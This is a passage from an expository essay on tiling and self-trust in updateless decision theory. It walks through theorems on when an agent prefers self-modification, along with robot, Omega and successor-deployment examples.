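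Under this assumption and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modification. If it did, its effective policy would be just as good overall as its actual one. The ordinary action in the effective policy would then have to look at least as good as the self-modification, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues remark that the agent trusts itself only because of a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good.

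### The third theorem

Their third theorem makes the agent reason about how it will decide. It needs five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* Each self-modification changes exactly one row of the policy. It can't change the row it belongs to, and it can't force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* A self-modification has the same expected utility as its lookalike would have if the policy already contained the changed row.
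- *Faith in joint argmax.* Consider the best combination of an action now and an action after some other observation. The agent must expect at least as much from "I will do whatever belongs to the best combination" as it would if it knew what that action was.
- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best combination.
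- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it always takes whichever action UDT 1.0 selects. It need not know which action that is.

The proof is a chain of comparisons, which we can follow with the robot's earlier numbers. Delivering at once is worth 0.6. Recharging is worth 0.81 if the robot then makes the long round on a full battery, and 0.45 if it makes the short round. A patch available today would recharge the battery and change the full-battery row to "short round".

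1. Installing the patch is worth 0.45. By fine-grained fairness, this is also the value of recharging and pretending to install the patch when the row already says "short round".
2. Keep that row as it is, and let the robot take its best ordinary action today. It delivers at once for 0.6. The value can't fall at this step, because pretending to install the patch was one of the ordinary actions.
3. Let the robot choose the other row as well. The best combination is to recharge today and make the long round on a full battery, which is worth 0.81. Again, the value can't fall when the robot has more to choose from.
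4. Replace the words "long round" with "whatever belongs to the best combination". By faith in joint argmax, the value doesn't fall.
5. Replace this description with "whatever looks best by itself when the battery is full". By action coordination, it refers to the same action, so the value stays the same.
6. The robot already knows that it will do whatever looks best by itself, so this condition adds no information and we can drop it. What remains is the value of the robot's best ordinary action today.

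The patch is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. The same argument applies to any patch that changes one row, so UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to install one. From step 4 onwards, the robot relies only on a description of how it will choose. It doesn't need to know that it will make the long round, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle.

### Testing the assumptions

The robot's `install(new_code)` can overwrite every row of its policy, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Demski and colleagues expect that a better theorem could allow much larger changes. But they also expect some limits to remain for agents that learn, because an agent that changes itself permanently can't observe all the consequences in finite time.

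The limit on changes simplifies the proof, but it also affects the result, because an agent may have good reason to make several changes at once even when it has no reason to make any single one. Suppose there are three occasions to press a button, and the agent gets $10 if it presses green every time, $5 if it presses red every time, and nothing otherwise. The agent is practically certain that it presses red on the other two occasions, so pressing red is worth about $5. Pressing green while changing one other row to green is worth almost nothing, because the third press will still be red. But a patch that changed both other rows to green would make pressing green worth $10.

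Faith in joint argmax requires the robot to know how good its choice will be before it knows what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Suppose the robot values "take route 7 on Tuesday" at 10. It isn't sure that its search on Tuesday will find route 7, so it values "take whichever route I find best" at only 9. It therefore prefers a patch that forces it to take route 7 over leaving the choice to Tuesday's program. Such a patch might be sensible, since the search may fail, but it prevents the robot from using anything it learns before Tuesday.

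An agent can also satisfy the assumption by overestimating its future choices. Suppose the best route is worth 10 and the robot's search on Tuesday usually returns one worth 6. If the robot expects 12 from the search, it will see no reason to install the patch. It will keep its program, as the theorem predicts, but its trust in that program is unjustified.

The proof also requires an agent with expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest using Christiano and colleagues' framework for this, but nobody can compute its probabilities in practice. Reflective oracles have a similar drawback. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, they let an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, so they don't explain how it could trust a successor it can't predict in detail.

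Some assumption of fairness is necessary, because without one agents could receive less merely for keeping their programs. But policy fairness also excludes ordinary reasons to install a patch. If `new_code` returns the same actions as `decide` and uses half as much battery power, the robot should install it. In the model, however, the two programs have the same effective policy and so must have the same value. The neighbour who opens his gate only to robots that share his goals also violates the assumption. The theorems cover replacements that would change what the robot chooses, but not the resources used to make the choice or who may be reading the code.

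### When the prior is bad

An updateless agent makes its choices from a prior, and the theorems assume nothing about how accurate that prior is. Suppose Omega tosses one coin and then returns every week. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks for $100 each week. If it landed heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid on tails. Under the prior, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent that has seen the coin land tails keeps paying indefinitely. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 because of a single toss.

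The agent's prior may also include much stranger worlds. Suppose it gives a 50 per cent chance to a world of lizards who will richly reward any agent that would have refused Omega's offer. The agent will then refuse Omega even after it sees that it is on Earth and not in the lizard world. A prior broad enough to learn from will probably include many such worlds, and an updateless agent will keep giving up rewards in the actual world to do better in them, even after it has ruled them out.

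One proposed remedy, *open-minded updatelessness*, lets the agent revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities or finds better principles for setting priors. A related proposal is that the agent should eventually act as if it had learned each thing it has observed, though perhaps only after a long delay. It could then pay Omega for a while and stop later. The objection is that the earlier agent has a reason to prevent any such revision, because the revised agent will refuse deals that the earlier agent wanted to accept. But the earlier agent may also expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its own, even without knowing what they will be, which gives it a reason to allow the revision. Nobody has found a general way to distinguish the observations an agent should act on from those it should ignore.

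Demski and colleagues use another version of the mugging to show that an updateless agent already takes some observations into account. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent sees several demonstration tosses before the official one. Omega asks for $10 if the official toss lands heads and pays up to $100 if it lands tails.

If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the demonstrations it actually saw, paying is worthwhile when the probability of heads is below 10/11. That probability is exactly 10/11 after nine demonstrations that all land heads and 11/12 after ten, so the agent should refuse after ten. If Omega instead sets the chance of the $100 payment by averaging over every series of demonstrations the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw. UDT 1.1 gives the right answer in both cases, using the evidence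 from the demonstrations when Omega does and ignoring it otherwise.

It is hard to get similar behaviour from an agent that is still working out the consequences of its beliefs. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so it makes little sense to ask what the inductor would have committed to on its first day. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some extra conditions on the inductor would be enough for a better tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

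### Tiling with errors

*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to extend the third theorem to agents that make mistakes. It first weakens faith in joint argmax by allowing the agent to undervalue its unknown later choice by up to ε. Every other step of the chain stays the same, so a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. Errors about coordination and about the agent's own decision procedure add two further terms to this bound.

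The note then considers an agent that learns from experience, and argues that under certain conditions all these errors average out to zero over time. This doesn't rule out a harmful mistake on a particular day. Suppose the robot overrates self-modification only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By day 10,000 it has made the mistake on 1 per cent of days, and the average keeps falling towards zero. But if a harmful patch is on offer on day 4, the robot may install it and be running different code by day 9. The note also still considers only patches that change one row.

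The proof requires that the agent's action after one observation give no evidence about its action after another. A numerical example shows why. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does later, and action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better whichever later action the agent takes. But if taking A is a sure sign of the worse later action, and taking B of the better one, the agent values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the agent's own later choice in place of the prediction. The note suggests either weakening the condition or requiring the agent to explore. Exploration would have to include actions the agent currently thinks are worse, which is risky when some of them are irreversible.

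### A successor that relies on its parent's correlations

Another challenge is that the successor an evidential agent would choose may not be updateless. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each have to deploy a program, which can then pay $1 to send the other person $10. Alice can deploy either a program that never pays or an updateless program that uses her prior and will almost certainly act as Bob's updateless program does. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy his updateless program or one that never pays.

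If Alice deploys the updateless program, it will pay. It calculates that refusing is worth about $0 and paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, because its own payment is evidence that Bob's updateless program pays too. But Finnveden supposes that Alice's choice of *which program to deploy* gives her no evidence about what Bob or his program will do. If Bob's program pays with probability r, she expects 10r dollars from deploying the program that never pays and 10r − 1 dollars from deploying the updateless one, so she deploys the one that never pays.

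Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent wants its successor to benefit the agents whose choices correlated with its own when it chose the successor, and to look for evidence about which agents those were. It doesn't want the successor to act on new correlations of its own. This resembles the causal robot's patch, which treats predictors differently depending on whether they read its program before or after Monday. The argument assumes that neither side can observe or predict the other's choice. Finnveden notes that the updateless program would be much better if Alice and Bob could each see which program the other had deployed.

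The argument seems to apply to updateless agents as well, because the decision to deploy a successor may correlate with different things than the successor's own decision does. Fine-grained fairness excludes such a case, because it requires that deploying a program that refuses be worth the same as already having a policy of refusing. In the example, deploying a program that refuses is worth 10r dollars, but a policy of refusing is worth about nothing, since it is evidence that Bob's updateless program refuses too.

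Supporters of the assumption say that modifying yourself now and deciding later are two ways of computing one policy, so a fair world should treat them alike. This is reasonable when a predictor responds only to what the agent finally does, but less plausible when a small program deploys a far more capable one that will act a thousand years later. The small program's decision probably correlates with those of other small programs, and its successor's decision with those of other very capable ones. If so, the small program may prefer a successor that doesn't follow updateless decision theory.

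### Programs that distrust one another

An agent can fail to trust its later self even when its successive programs all have the same utility function and predict one another correctly. Suppose a new program runs the robot each day. Each program can choose the long round for 8 points, the short round for 3, or idling for 0, and it discounts later days by a factor of 0.9. Each program makes the short round if every earlier program did so, and otherwise idles.

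Under this rule the robot makes the short round forever, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If today's program made the long round instead, it would score 8 and every later program would idle. The short round is therefore the best choice for each program, given what the others will do. But if all of them made the long round, the total would be 80.

The successive programs are in a Nash equilibrium, and people can fall into similar patterns. Someone who wants to work hard may stay up late every night because he doesn't believe he would use the next morning well if he went to bed early. He gets some work done, but less than he would if he could rely on himself.

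The robot's pattern depends on the threat that if one program makes the long round, the next must idle, even though it could score 8 by delivering and would lose nothing later. A program that chose its best action at that point would ignore this rule. Game theorists often exclude equilibria that depend on such threats. But people sometimes punish themselves or others even when they lose by it, so a theory of real agents may need to allow some of these equilibria.

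Agents might escape such patterns by adopting an identity. A recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because she sees herself as someone who doesn't drink, without calculating how one drink would change her predictions about next week. If each program in a series expects the others to act according to the same simple description of themselves, they can cooperate without working out one another's beliefs. This is still a conjecture, and nobody has proved which descriptions would be stable or how a series of programs would come to share one.

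Self-modification can also end the pattern if it covers enough later days. Suppose today's program can force tomorrow's to make the long round but can't change any program after that. If both make the long round, all the later programs idle and the total is 8 + 0.9 × 8 = 15.2, which is less than 30. If today's program can replace the rule for every later day, it makes the long round and installs a successor that always does the same, for a total of 80.
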